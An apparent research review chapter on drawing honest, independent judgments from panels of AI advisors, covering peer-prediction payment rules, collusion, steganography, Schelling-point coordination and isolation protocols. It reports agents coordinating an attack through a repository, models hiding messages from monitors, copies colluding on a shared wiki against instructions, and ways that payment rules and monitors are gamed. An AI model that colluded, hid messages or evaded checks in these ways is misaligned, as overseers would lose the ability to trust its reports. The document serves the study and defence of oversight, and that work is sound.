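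These rules also depend on finding out what happened. If the company cancels the release because one advisor objected, it may never learn whether the objection was right, and it has no outcome to base the payments on.

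## How can honest dissent be rewarded when nobody can check the answer?

Without an outcome to check against, the company can only compare each advisor's report with the others. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment rules for this situation. The simplest rule pays advisors for agreeing with each other, which gives them a reason to hide what they have found.

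### Why paying for agreement suppresses dissent

Suppose the company gives an advisor one point whenever its report matches a second advisor's. The first advisor has found a fault in the release that is hard to spot, so it expects the second advisor to report a fault only 30% of the time. It can therefore expect 0.3 points for reporting the fault and 0.7 for staying silent, so the rule discourages it from reporting what the second advisor probably missed.

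Lehmann traces this rule to a 2004 computer game in which two players scored if they gave the same label to a picture. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx is better off writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Everyone is guessing the majority's answer, so the game reveals common knowledge at best.

*Reciprocal scoring* is meant to reduce this problem by randomly splitting forecasters into groups and paying each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's median. A group's median is often more accurate than a single member's forecast, so predicting it is closer to predicting the truth.

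Lehmann describes a 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts. One group had no reward for accuracy, one earned a proper score based on the outcome, and one was told it would earn most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. The group predicting superforecasters was significantly more accurate than the group with no reward. It was slightly less accurate than the group scored on outcomes, but that difference could be chance. It also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the group scored on outcomes.

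The experiment tested the method under easier conditions than the company's panel would. Participants predicted the answers of experts whom they may have trusted more than themselves, and who were themselves scored on real outcomes. When three advisors predict one another, none of them is scored on real outcomes. Reciprocal scoring also gives an advisor little reason to report something that the other group is unlikely to know. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect Covid deaths. Their median estimates were similar, but nobody could check whether they were right.

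### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

Rewarding advisors simply for agreeing ignores how much one advisor's finding changes what another is likely to report. Suppose that each advisor reports a fault in 10% of releases. If the first advisor finds a fault in this release, its estimate of the chance that the second will report one rises from 10% to 30%. "No fault" is still the likelier match, but "fault" is now much more likely than usual. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that reward a report for this kind of change, because an honest report helps to predict what others will say.

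The original 2005 version required the overseer to know what the advisors believed beforehand and how they would revise those beliefs. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, avoids this by asking each advisor two questions: what is your answer, and what share of the others will give each answer? An advisor that gives answer k then earns

log(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ),

where x̄ₖ is the share of advisors who gave that answer and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. An answer pays when it is more common than the group expected. A second score rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

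Suppose 100 advisors examine the release and 30 find the fault. Those 30 predict that 30% of the panel will report it. The other 70 predict about 8%, which is what the figures of 10% and 30% imply for an advisor that found nothing. The geometric mean of all the predictions is about 12%, so "fault" is two and a half times as common as predicted and scores log(0.30/0.12), or about 0.93. The majority answer, "no fault", has a 70% share against a predicted 85%, so it scores −0.19. The advisors that found the fault therefore score higher by reporting it, even though most of the panel disagrees. If all 100 said "no fault" and predicted that everyone would, each would score log(1), or zero.

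The Bayesian truth serum needs a large panel, but *multi-task* rules work with two advisors if they answer many similar questions. A simple version adds one point if their reports on the same release match, and deducts one point if the first advisor's report on that release matches the second advisor's report on an unrelated one. The advisor that found the fault now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for reporting it and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for staying silent.

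The table shows what each advisor earns on average, using the same probabilities.

| How the two advisors report | Match on same release | Match on unrelated releases | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honestly | 86% | 82% | 0.04 |
| One honestly, one always "no fault" | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Both always "no fault" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both "fault" for the longest 10% of code changes | 100% | 82% | 0.18 |
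| Both "fault" for the longest 50% of code changes | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Always giving the same answer earns nothing, as intended. But two advisors that judge the code only by its length can earn more than twelve times as much as honest ones. Both can read the length of the change without error, whereas real faults are hard to find and the advisors often disagree about them. The subtraction doesn't remove the gain because the cue, like the truth, varies from release to release. The advisors don't need to plan this, since models that make similar mistakes may already rely on the same cue. The Bayesian truth serum resists this trick because, if everyone recognizes the cue, everyone also predicts the resulting answer, so it is not surprisingly common.

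### Coalitions that report falsely

People do learn to exploit these rules. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and could see what each combination of reports would pay. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while people who received a fixed fee were more truthful. The experiment favoured the fixed fee because coordination was easy and honest reporting took no effort. An advisor may need to spend hours looking for a fault, and a fixed fee gives them no reason to do so.

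The Bayesian truth serum can also reward part of the panel for colluding. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a version that weights its two scores equally, so the advisors' rewards add up to zero and the panel as a whole can't gain by colluding. But suppose that nobody finds a fault and 40 of the 100 advisors agree to report one. The 60 honest advisors predict that 8% will report a fault, while the 40 colluders correctly predict 40%. Reports of a fault are then more common than the panel predicted on average, so each colluder gains about 0.97 and the honest advisors lose the same total. Colluders can hide a real fault in the same way if the honest advisors expect most of the panel to report it.

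Mytsyk and colleagues also prove that the serum rewards inverted answers as much as honest ones. If every advisor said "fault" when it found none and "no fault" when it found one, only the labels would change. A few questions with known answers would expose the inversion.

An advisor may also collude with whoever it is supposed to be checking. Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*, study a "source" that knows the truth and can influence what several observers see. They prove that a payment rule can make honesty strictly the best choice only if no two truths could produce the same pattern of observations.

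Their example of proving a location shows why. Two observers stand at either end of a ten-kilometre road and estimate the source's distance from how quickly it replies. The source can delay its replies to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer. If it is four kilometres from the first observer and six from the second, it can't pass as being seven from the first, because it would have to seem only three from the second. If the second observer colludes with the source, however, only the first observer's measurement is left to check the claim, and the source can stretch that from four kilometres to seven.

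When some observers collude with the source, a rule can make honesty strictly best for the source only if the other observers' signals would still reveal the truth. This result assumes that everyone, including the overseer, knows which observers are colluding, and the problem is harder if the overseer doesn't. In the company's case, the source could be the AI agent that wrote the software. If that agent colludes with two of the three reviewers, the third must see evidence that a faulty release couldn't produce. Independent test results might qualify, but the agent's own summary would not.

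Milionis and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for observers that act separately. If there is any chance, however small, that one observer is unconditionally honest, then honest reporting is the only equilibrium under their payment rule, meaning that in any other pattern of behaviour someone could gain by changing course alone. But the incentive to be honest shrinks with that chance. With ten observers and a 1% chance that a particular one is honest, the chance of facing that observer when it is honest is only about 0.1%, which might be too small to affect training.

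The company could create a stronger incentive by checking a few answers itself. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if the overseer only sometimes learns the truth. Suppose the company picks one release in twenty at random, tests it exhaustively whatever the advisors said, and multiplies the payment by twenty. Each advisor then expects the same payment as if the company checked every release. The company could also use an arbitrage-free rule on the tested releases, because it would know the outcome, which the rule requires. Peer prediction is most useful where even occasional checks are impossible.

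### Peer prediction with language models

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train a model not to give in to its user. They asked SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, true-or-false questions accompanied by a user's opinion. The model answered each question 64 times and each time predicted how many people would answer "true". The 64 answers formed the panel, so training required no answer key. Training reduced the share of answers changed by the user's opinion from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers gave similar results, with 5% of answers changing.

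The experiment supports the method more than it supports the theory behind it. When the researchers removed the score for accurate predictions, the model collapsed onto a single answer and was right only about half the time. This fits the theory, because a model earns a reward when it gives one answer more often than it predicts. But rewarding only the predictions worked almost as well as the full rule, although that reward doesn't depend on the model's answer. Three of the other four models they trained showed no significant improvement on the same questions, and the researchers ran each version only once.

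Mytsyk and colleagues also compared other rules. One variant of the serum has stronger guarantees for small groups, but it produced no significant improvement. A simpler rule, which requires no predictions and gives a larger reward for matching on a rare answer, worked about as well as the original. The researchers suspect that the extra reward for rare answers matters most, though the variant also gave noisier rewards. If they are right, this would help an overseer who wants to hear dissent. The experiment didn't test collusion, because the 64 answers came from one model that never processed them together. The reward also favours what the model already believes, including its mistakes.

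Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used a multi-task rule with three different judges of about 7 billion parameters, which decided whether another model's answers were correct. For each pair of judges, the rule counts how often both say "correct" (a), how often both say "incorrect" (d), and how often they disagree in each direction (b and c). It computes

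ad − bc

separately for two halves of the questions and multiplies the results. A judge that always gives the same verdict earns zero, because one term in each product is then zero.

Ten rounds of adjusting the judges' verdicts to this reward raised the accuracy of their majority vote to 70.7% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 60.0% for the best existing method. The individual judges began with accuracies of 42%, 46% and 63% on that test, and all ended between 68% and 69%. On hard science questions, the vote reached only 22.5%, compared with 18.1% for the best existing method, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Because the process is meant to make the judges' verdicts more consistent, an overseer looking for dissent should also keep the original verdicts.

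Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is each judge's best strategy, assuming that the judges' errors are independent given the correct answer. They justify this assumption by noting that the judges run separately, but even models from different companies make correlated errors. A shared cue breaks the assumption and can produce a high score under this rule. If two judges follow a cue that divides four questions evenly, ad − bc is 2 × 2 = 4, the highest possible value. Two honest judges that disagree on one of the four questions would get at most 2.

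These rules only work with short answers that the overseer can count. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) extends the idea to written explanations. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one advisor's answer before and after reading a second advisor's answer. The second advisor's reward is the increase in log-probability. If the probability triples, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1.

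Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert used to produce the scores had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better than direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion. The method was generally best at spotting deception when the advisors were much larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it depends more on what an honest advisor tells it.

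A larger expert can make the scores misleading. In one test, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, while direct ratings by a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The company would have to test several experts on questions with known answers before trusting any of them.

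Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only an advisor that deceives alone, but in their experiments they told one, two or three of four copies of the same model to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The experiments did not have the deceivers agree on a common story. Deceivers that did would make one another's answers easier to predict, so real collusion could be harder to detect.

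### Paying an advisor and training one

Incentives work differently on people, who often respond to what they are told about a payment rule. Most experiments with the Bayesian truth serum told participants that honesty would earn them the most, which is not always true. According to Lehmann, that statement reliably makes answers more honest. In one study, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings without the statement and 47% with it, while people who actually had to donate gave 44%. Such studies test the statement more than the payment formula. A model may also respond to a description of the payment rule in its instructions, which Mytsyk and colleagues suggest is one reason why rewarding predictions alone worked.

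*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training, which changes the model itself, from the usual incentive problem in economics. An auctioneer can get bidders with fixed goals to reveal what an object is worth to them, but only by actually giving it to the winner. A developer wants training to produce a model that stays honest later, when no reward follows. Even a perfect reward rule therefore leaves open what the model learned from being rewarded.

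Suppose the company trains a model to judge code, using an engineer's verdicts as the correct answers, and the engineer makes no mistakes during training. A model that reports its own best judgment would get full marks, and so would a model that predicts what the engineer would conclude. The two models differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, where the company most needs an honest report. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the model that predicts the engineer, provided that it scores only behaviour and doesn't favour one fully capable model over another. They don't show how likely this is, and real training methods may favour one kind of model. If the engineer's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the model can learn, they prove that every fully capable model will predict the engineer.

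A "fully capable" model makes the best possible choice under every change in circumstances, which is a demanding condition. The proofs also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables and understand questions the same way. Honesty here means giving the single most likely answer, not a probability like the forecasts in the earlier sections. The theorems don't rule out training that uses a model's internal activity as well as its answers.

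Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator that marks answers according to its own best guess, so their theorems don't directly cover peer prediction. But the same worry applies, because an advisor trained on its peers' reports may learn to predict those peers. If they all rely on the length of a code change, that pattern is easy to learn.

Training can also make agents less responsive to bad incentives. In *PROVE*'s experiments, fewer than 200 training interactions nearly eliminated collusion, even though the feedback during the task still favoured it. The trained agents received feedback contradicting their verdicts more often than before, but they stopped basing their approval of a partner's work on it. However, their training reward relied on verified evidence, which the company doesn't have when it can't check the answer.

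## Can models coordinate on an answer without the overseer noticing?

A coalition can exploit a payment rule only if its members settle on what to report. Freeman and colleagues assumed that forecasters could talk to each other. AI advisors could do the same if they can write somewhere the overseer doesn't look. They might also hide messages in text the overseer reads, or choose the same answer without communicating because that answer stands out to all of them.

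### Open messages in unwatched places

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another used an internal software repository as a message board and organized an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. In September, researchers reported that AI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a public wiki in May and June, mostly to help one another with their tasks. Overseers could have read these edits, but only if they knew to look on the wiki. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes both incidents, citing investigations by the evaluation group METR and by Von Arx and colleagues.

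Finding the messages may not be enough, because agents don't always do what they write. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, therefore audit messages and actions separately. Their teams of agents schedule meetings, assign software tasks or transfer hospital patients. Each task has a formula for the value of every outcome, so an auditor can calculate an agent's *regret*, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. The auditor then calculates

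coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition.

If each member of the coalition could have gained 1 point by switching and each agent outside it could have gained 3, the coalition's advantage is 2. A separate model reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

The researchers tested 19 models by giving two agents a private channel. When the agents were not told to collude, the pair's advantage rose in 11 models, but the collusion rating rose by at least a point in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximize its joint reward, each measure rose in 15 models.

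The advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, which is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the channel had no effect, chance would produce a rise in at least that many models about a third of the time. Two agents with an extra channel might also do better by dividing their work sensibly. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

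The audit shows why an overseer needs to measure both the agents' messages and the advantage their coalition gains, since the two were only weakly related across models. Some agents planned to collude but often chose actions that didn't serve the plan, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". In other cases the coalition gained an advantage while its messages looked harmless. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion.

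The audit assumes the auditor knows who belongs to the coalition. With three advisors, the company could check all four possible coalitions. With ten, there would be 1,013, and some would look suspicious by chance.

### Finding a partner

To collude, an agent may first have to find out which other agents will join in. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Who Else Is In?*, studied this with groups of three, five or seven agents discussing a software project. Two agents in each group were "schemers", and neither was told whether there was another schemer or which agent it was. They had up to 15 rounds of public discussion and succeeded if each privately named the other.

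Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 70% of groups of three and 37% of groups of seven, compared with 25% and 3% for random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded without guidance. When the researchers advised the schemers to make vague approaches that could pass as ordinary work, Claude succeeded in 90% of groups of three and 60% of groups of seven, and GPT-5.1 in 43% and 3%. The researchers told the schemers to look for a partner, so these figures don't measure how often models would look for one on their own.

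Monitors missed most of Gemini's successes without guidance. When allowed to wrongly accuse 5% of the innocent agents, they caught 17% to 45% of these successes, depending on the monitor. The innocent agents were told to report suspicious behaviour but never reported a schemer.

The monitors may have understood more than these figures suggest. In a simpler game, one model sent a vague invitation to collude, and a partner and a monitor both read it. The monitors recognized it as an attempt to collude in 81% to 99% of cases, but punished it less than a direct invitation. When they held back, they explained that the message could be innocent. A monitor needs more evidence to justify a penalty than a partner needs to take a chance. An overseer who consults advisors can act on weaker evidence than a monitor needs, for example by putting the question to a fresh copy of the model, which does little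 harm if the suspicion was wrong.

### Hidden messages

*Steganography* means hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary to an observer. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* described the danger it poses in groups of AI agents in 2024, when models often could not do it.

Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, tested newer models in a simulated security incident. One agent knew which of four network connections was malicious but had instructions to keep this secret. It wrote summaries of a public report that contained no clue. A monitor checked each summary separately, and then a second agent read it and chose a connection to block. Both agents learned whether the choice was right. The agents started with no shared code, and their parameters didn't change. After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents chose correctly 98.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. The monitor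 approved every summary in the final test.

Success depended on the pair's shared history. When the second agent read the same summaries without that history, it was right only 26% of the time. Success also depended on the model. Accuracy reached 96% with GPT-5.6 Terra as the sender but stayed near chance with GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three of ten games, and the monitor rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages.

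In a related test, pairs that stopped getting feedback after the eighth round finished about 29 percentage points below pairs that kept getting it. Advisors that start each question afresh and never learn how the panel scored would therefore lack much of what these pairs relied on. They could still share some expectations from training, and Sol agents sometimes interpreted messages the same way before any contact.

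An overseer can also have another model rewrite each message before passing it on. Dineen and colleagues found that this disrupted hidden communication between pairs of models that had already learned it. But when the rewriting began with the first exchange, all three pairs tested still learned to communicate secretly. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that some hidden content survives ordinary paraphrasing, although a paraphraser given the hiding strategy can remove much of it.

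**Restricting what advisors can write** helps because a hidden message needs room. *Feedback Coding Enables Inference-Time Covert Agentic Communication* (2026) found that hidden communication was reliable only when the visible conversation was long and varied enough. A fixed format removes many of the choices that could carry a message. But as Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, points out, some capacity remains while the sender can choose among several valid messages. With M valid messages to choose from, each one can carry up to

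log₂ M bits,

where one bit distinguishes two possibilities. An advisor that can report any whole percentage from 0 to 100 has 101 choices, or about 6.7 bits. Allowing only multiples of ten reduces this to about 3.5 bits, and allowing only yes or no reduces it to one. The overseer loses detail in return, since two advisors who put the chance of failure at 60% and 90% would both answer yes.

Even a one-bit message can do a lot of damage. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) starts from a 1973 puzzle about a program that handles a customer's confidential data and also writes the bill. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount charged. Restricting the possible charges limits how much the program can leak, but not necessarily the harm. If the sender and receiver already have the same idea of which fact matters most, the message only has to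 convey whether that fact is true. For example, one of the company's advisors might only need to tell another that this is the release to let through. Limiting message size works better when the dangerous information is spread over many details.

An overseer can sometimes detect a hidden message from its effects without decoding it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare the receiver with a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code:

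steganographic gap = receiver's gain from the message − trusted model's gain from it.

In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, the receiver was right 98.8% of the time with its history and about 26% of the time without it. If both versions would do equally well with no message, the gap by this method is about 73 percentage points. The method needs a task on which the hidden information would measurably improve performance. It also needs a trusted model that differs from the receiver only in not knowing the code, because otherwise the gap may just reflect a difference in skill.

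### Coordination without messages

Two strangers who have to meet in a city but can't contact each other might both go to the main railway station at noon. Such choices are called Schelling points, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied them in 1960. Copies of one model should be good at finding them, because the same options stand out to each copy.

Tan and colleagues measured this by giving between 2 and 128 copies of a model the same quiz at the same time. Its four questions asked what share of workers in each of four US states had construction jobs. The researchers made up the answers so that no copy could know them from training. Half of the copies had two of the answers in their private notes, and the other half had the other two.

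The copies could read and edit a shared wiki with no search function or list of pages. A copy could read a page only by typing its exact title, so two copies could communicate there only if they chose the same title. In the instructions, the copies were told that anyone taking the quiz could edit the wiki, but that they must not share answers or use anyone else's. They weren't told that the other participants were copies.

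Each time a copy lacked an answer, it had one chance to collude. The researchers counted the chance as used if the copy read the true value on a page where another copy had written it, and then gave that answer. The collusion rate is

uses / chances.

| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 58.4% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.5% | 22.0% | 42.2% |
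| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 3.1% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.5% | 73.2% | 93.2% |
| **Average** | 17% | 39% | 56% |

The rate rises because a copy needs only one of the others to have posted the answer under the title it picks. If each of the h copies that know the answer does so with probability π, the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − π)ʰ.

If π is 5%, this gives 5% with two copies (h = 1), 34% with 16 (h = 8) and 96% with 128 (h = 64). The average rate in the experiment rose more slowly than this, partly because a copy that picks an unusual title is unlikely to find anything, no matter how many other copies there are.

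The researchers used each model's behaviour in pairs to predict its collusion rate in groups of up to 16, with a typical error of about two percentage points. In groups of 32 or more, four of the five models colluded more than predicted, partly because copies could see what many others had done. Gemma copies posted an answer 38% of the time after reading a page with 16 to 31 notes, and 68% of the time after reading one with 32 to 63. When the researchers showed pairs of Gemma copies a page from a 64-copy game, their posting rate rose from 20% to 63%. Qwen3-8B copies sometimes gave up on the wiki after finding only their own note on a page, which rarely happened in large groups.

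The researchers ran 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the rule against sharing. The rule lowered collusion in eight models, raised it in two and made no clear difference in four. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55% of its opportunities without the rule and never with it. Gemma colluded in 73% of its opportunities with the rule, 11 points more than without it. An overseer therefore can't assume that forbidding coordination will prevent it, and has to test each model.

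More capable models did not collude more. Without the rule, the collusion rate had no clear relation to accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With the rule, it fell as accuracy rose, but mostly because the four Claude models hardly colluded. The game measures what models choose to do as well as what they can do. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never used the wiki, so its result is weak evidence of whether it could have found the other copies. This comparison also covered only games with 16 copies, and the largest groups contained only open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

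Groups that mixed Qwen3-8B and Gemma colluded less than the weighted average of the two models alone. The shortfall was 15 percentage points with two copies of each, 11 with four of each and 6 with eight of each. The models preferred different titles. If p(t) and q(t) are the shares of each model's choices that go to title t, one copy of each will pick the same title with probability

Σ p(t)q(t).

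This was about 5% for Qwen and Gemma, against 30% for two Qwen copies and 64% for two Gemma copies. If a share x of the group is Gemma, the chance that two random copies match falls below the weighted average by

x(1 − x) Σ [p(t) − q(t)]².

On average, mixing models can't make matching answers more common, but copies of the same model still coordinated with each other. In a group of four Qwen and four Gemma copies, each model's copies colluded about as much as they did in a group of four on their own. A company that mixes two models and uses many copies of each may therefore end up with two coalitions.

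The wiki could spread false answers too. When Qwen3-4B copies didn't know an answer, they posted an invented number 86% of the time. In one test with 16 copies, the copies used the true value 54% of the time. Adding a note that agreed with that value raised the rate to 75%, while adding a wrong note lowered it to 38%. An overseer who saw many copies give the same number could think they had each found it separately, when they had all read it on the same page.

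The company's advisors would have a much easier task than the copies in the game, because they would only have to match a yes or a no instead of an exact title. If all three wanted the release approved, each could say yes without using a wiki or a code to coordinate. The overseer would then have no messages to read, and could only study the pattern of answers or look inside the models.

### Would very capable advisors always collude?

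*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) argues that an overseer can keep several highly capable AI systems from colluding against it, although some researchers expect them to collude however the overseer arranges them. Collusion becomes harder with more participants, especially if one refusal would ruin the plan. It also becomes harder when the participants have different histories and goals, can't communicate freely, make one-off decisions and don't share knowledge of their situation.

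Developers have practical reasons to create most of these conditions anyway. A company might have some models propose changes to its software and others compete to find faults in those changes. Any one of the critics could then expose a deception. The company could also give each model only the information it needs, and use fixed models that don't remember earlier questions.

Critics imagine twenty systems, much more intelligent than their designer, that would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another. These systems would understand the designer's incentives as well as the designer does. Each could predict how the others would behave and, without exchanging messages, cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. Copies of one model might find this even easier, because each can expect the others to make the same decision.

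Drexler replies that systems this capable would also realize that the others include critics and competitors with different aims, and would correctly judge collusion to be risky. He accepts that an overseer must sometimes treat copies of a system as a single source of information, and recommends using different systems for roles such as proposer and critic. He claims only that *some* arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute his argument.

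Critics find that standard unhelpful because a developer has to choose the design most likely to work. Models trained on much of the same text may also have more in common than their roles suggest. One critic accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts they could do enough to protect people from stronger ones. Drexler answers that the weaker systems could still do limited tasks such as designing and testing defences.

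Experiments have tested parts of this dispute, though with models far less capable than the critics have in mind. Results from the mixed swarms support Drexler on diversity. Dineen and colleagues' results support limiting shared history, since hidden communication between their pairs failed without shared history. The effect of group size depends on how many participants the collusion needs, so the swarm study does not necessarily contradict Drexler on this point, even though larger groups colluded more.

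Suppose each advisor would join a scheme with probability 30%, independently of the others.

| Advisors | Everyone joins | At least two join |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 85% |

In the quiz, a copy could benefit as soon as any other copy had posted the answer, so adding copies made collusion easier. If the company releases software only when every advisor approves, a scheme to approve a faulty release needs all of them to join, so adding advisors makes it harder. But the same rule lets a single dishonest advisor block a good release. Copies also don't decide independently, so adding more would protect the company much less than the table suggests.

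The experiments don't settle the central disagreement, because they don't show whether very capable advisors would all prefer the same outcome over the one the overseer wants. If they share such a preference and can each work out that the others do too, keeping them apart may do little to prevent coordination. If their aims differ, they may predict one another accurately and learn only that the others won't cooperate.

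### When debaters don't really oppose each other

When two models argue for competing answers before a judge, the judge relies on each to expose the other's mistakes. The models can undermine this by agreeing on an outcome while appearing to disagree. For example, if the debater arguing that a release is unsafe has found a serious fault but mentions only minor ones, the judge will probably approve the release. The judge may also be more confident than if it had asked one model, because it has heard two sides argue.

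Making one debater's win the other's loss creates opposition only if they care most about winning. Suppose two debaters are arguing over whether a release is safe, and each gains 1 point for winning and 2 points if the release goes ahead. The debater arguing "unsafe" gets 1 point if it wins and 2 if it loses, so it does better by losing. It is also a mistake to train both debaters on their combined score for winning, because that total is the same whoever wins, so neither has a reason to find the other's errors.

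*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a way to judge whether debaters are acting as one agent. It counts a group as a collective agent if a simpler causal model, with a single goal-directed agent in the group's place, correctly predicts what the group does and how it responds to changes. The members don't need to share the group's goal. In a common machine-learning design, an "actor" is trained to choose actions that a "critic" rates highly, while the critic is trained only to predict the reward accurately. Together they behave like one agent that maximizes the reward, although neither has that goal.

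Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out this kind of agency. For any simpler model that faithfully represents the detailed one, it requires that

- situations that differ in the information behind the group's decision also differ in the simpler model; and
- each member follows a fixed rule that stays the same when the rest of the system changes, including the other members' rules.

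The group's rule is then fixed too. By their definition, a non-trivial agent must change how it acts in response to at least some changes around it, so the group can't be a non-trivial agent.

Debaters trained against each other don't meet the second condition, because each adapts to the other and to the judge. The result therefore leaves open whether they are a collective agent. Meeting the conditions wouldn't make the debate honest. Two debaters that always follow the rule "never mention a security flaw" would mislead the judge without being a non-trivial collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to debate, but haven't worked out how.

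They did show how to measure how well a group can be described as a single agent. In a simulation, they changed the preferences of 1,000 citizens in five countries who voted on pollution levels. When the median vote set the level, treating each country as one agent made predictions 89% more accurate than assuming nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen set it, the predictions were 9% worse than that baseline. The company could try something similar by changing what one debater gains from winning and checking whether the pair responds as if it had a single goal.

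A simpler test is to plant a known fault in some releases. If a model finds the fault when it reviews the code by itself, but repeatedly fails to mention it when assigned to argue that the release is unsafe, the company has good reason to doubt that the debaters are really opposing each other.

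## Which forms of isolation keep first judgments independent?

The test with planted faults works because the overseer knows what the model reports when it reviews the code alone. An overseer can get a similar comparison on every question by collecting sealed first answers, but how independent those answers are depends on how well the advisors are isolated. Even an advisor that can't see its peers' answers may still guess them.

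### A protocol with sealed first answers

For its software release, the company could proceed like this:

1. It puts the question to each advisor in a separate session, with no access to the other advisors or to any place where they could leave notes.
2. Each advisor gives a probability that the release will fail, along with its reasons and the evidence for them. The company stores these answers where no advisor can change them.
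3. The company passes the reasons and evidence to the other advisors, but leaves out names, probabilities and vote counts.
4. Each advisor gives a final probability. If it has changed its answer, it names the evidence that changed it.
5. The overseer sees the first and final answers side by side, with every change and the reason given for it.

Suppose the first answers are 40%, 50% and 90%, and the final ones are 40%, 45% and 60%. The average has fallen from 60% to 48%. An overseer needs both sets to see that the third advisor dropped 30 points and ask why, because the final answers alone show three advisors in mild doubt. If the advisor names no new evidence, the company should still treat the 90% as a warning.

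If the company rewards its advisors for accuracy, it should score the first answers as well as the final ones. Otherwise an advisor could skip the work of the first round and wait for the others' evidence.

The third step leaves out the verdicts because they can change an advisor's answer without giving the advisor a reason to change it, as they did in Hao and colleagues' experiment. Descriptions of who gave a verdict may matter too. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) tests how models revise an answer after reading that another assistant gave the opposite one. Some prompts present that assistant as a specialist in the subject, and others give no description or say that it has no special expertise. One version tells the model to rely on the source text, not on how the assistant is described, if the disagreement brings no new evidence. The company could add a similar instruction to the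 fourth step.

### What each kind of isolation can prevent

| Measure | Conformity | Hidden messages | Schelling points | Correlated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contexts | Prevents it in first answers | Blocks direct messages, but not notes left in shared files or tools | No effect | No effect |
| No shared memory | Stops earlier majorities from influencing new answers | Removes the history that advisors use to develop a code | Removes habits learned together, but not those from training | No effect |
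| Restricted messages | Reduces it if verdicts and vote counts are left out | Limits how much a message can carry, though one bit may be enough | No effect | No effect |
| Different models | No reliable effect | May make a shared code harder to develop | Makes matching choices rarer, but hardly for a plain yes or no | Reduces it modestly |
| Different evidence | Gives an advisor a reason to hold out, or to defer to a better-informed peer | Little effect | Removes some shared cues | Reduces errors from missing or misleading material, but not those from training |

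The first three measures control what passes between advisors, so they can't remove a mistake or preference that the advisors already share. The company needs different models or different evidence to do that.

Giving agents different evidence also makes an agreement to collude harder to enforce. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that an agent that sees only part of the situation can't tell whether a partner broke the agreement or saw something different.

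### A different model for each viewpoint

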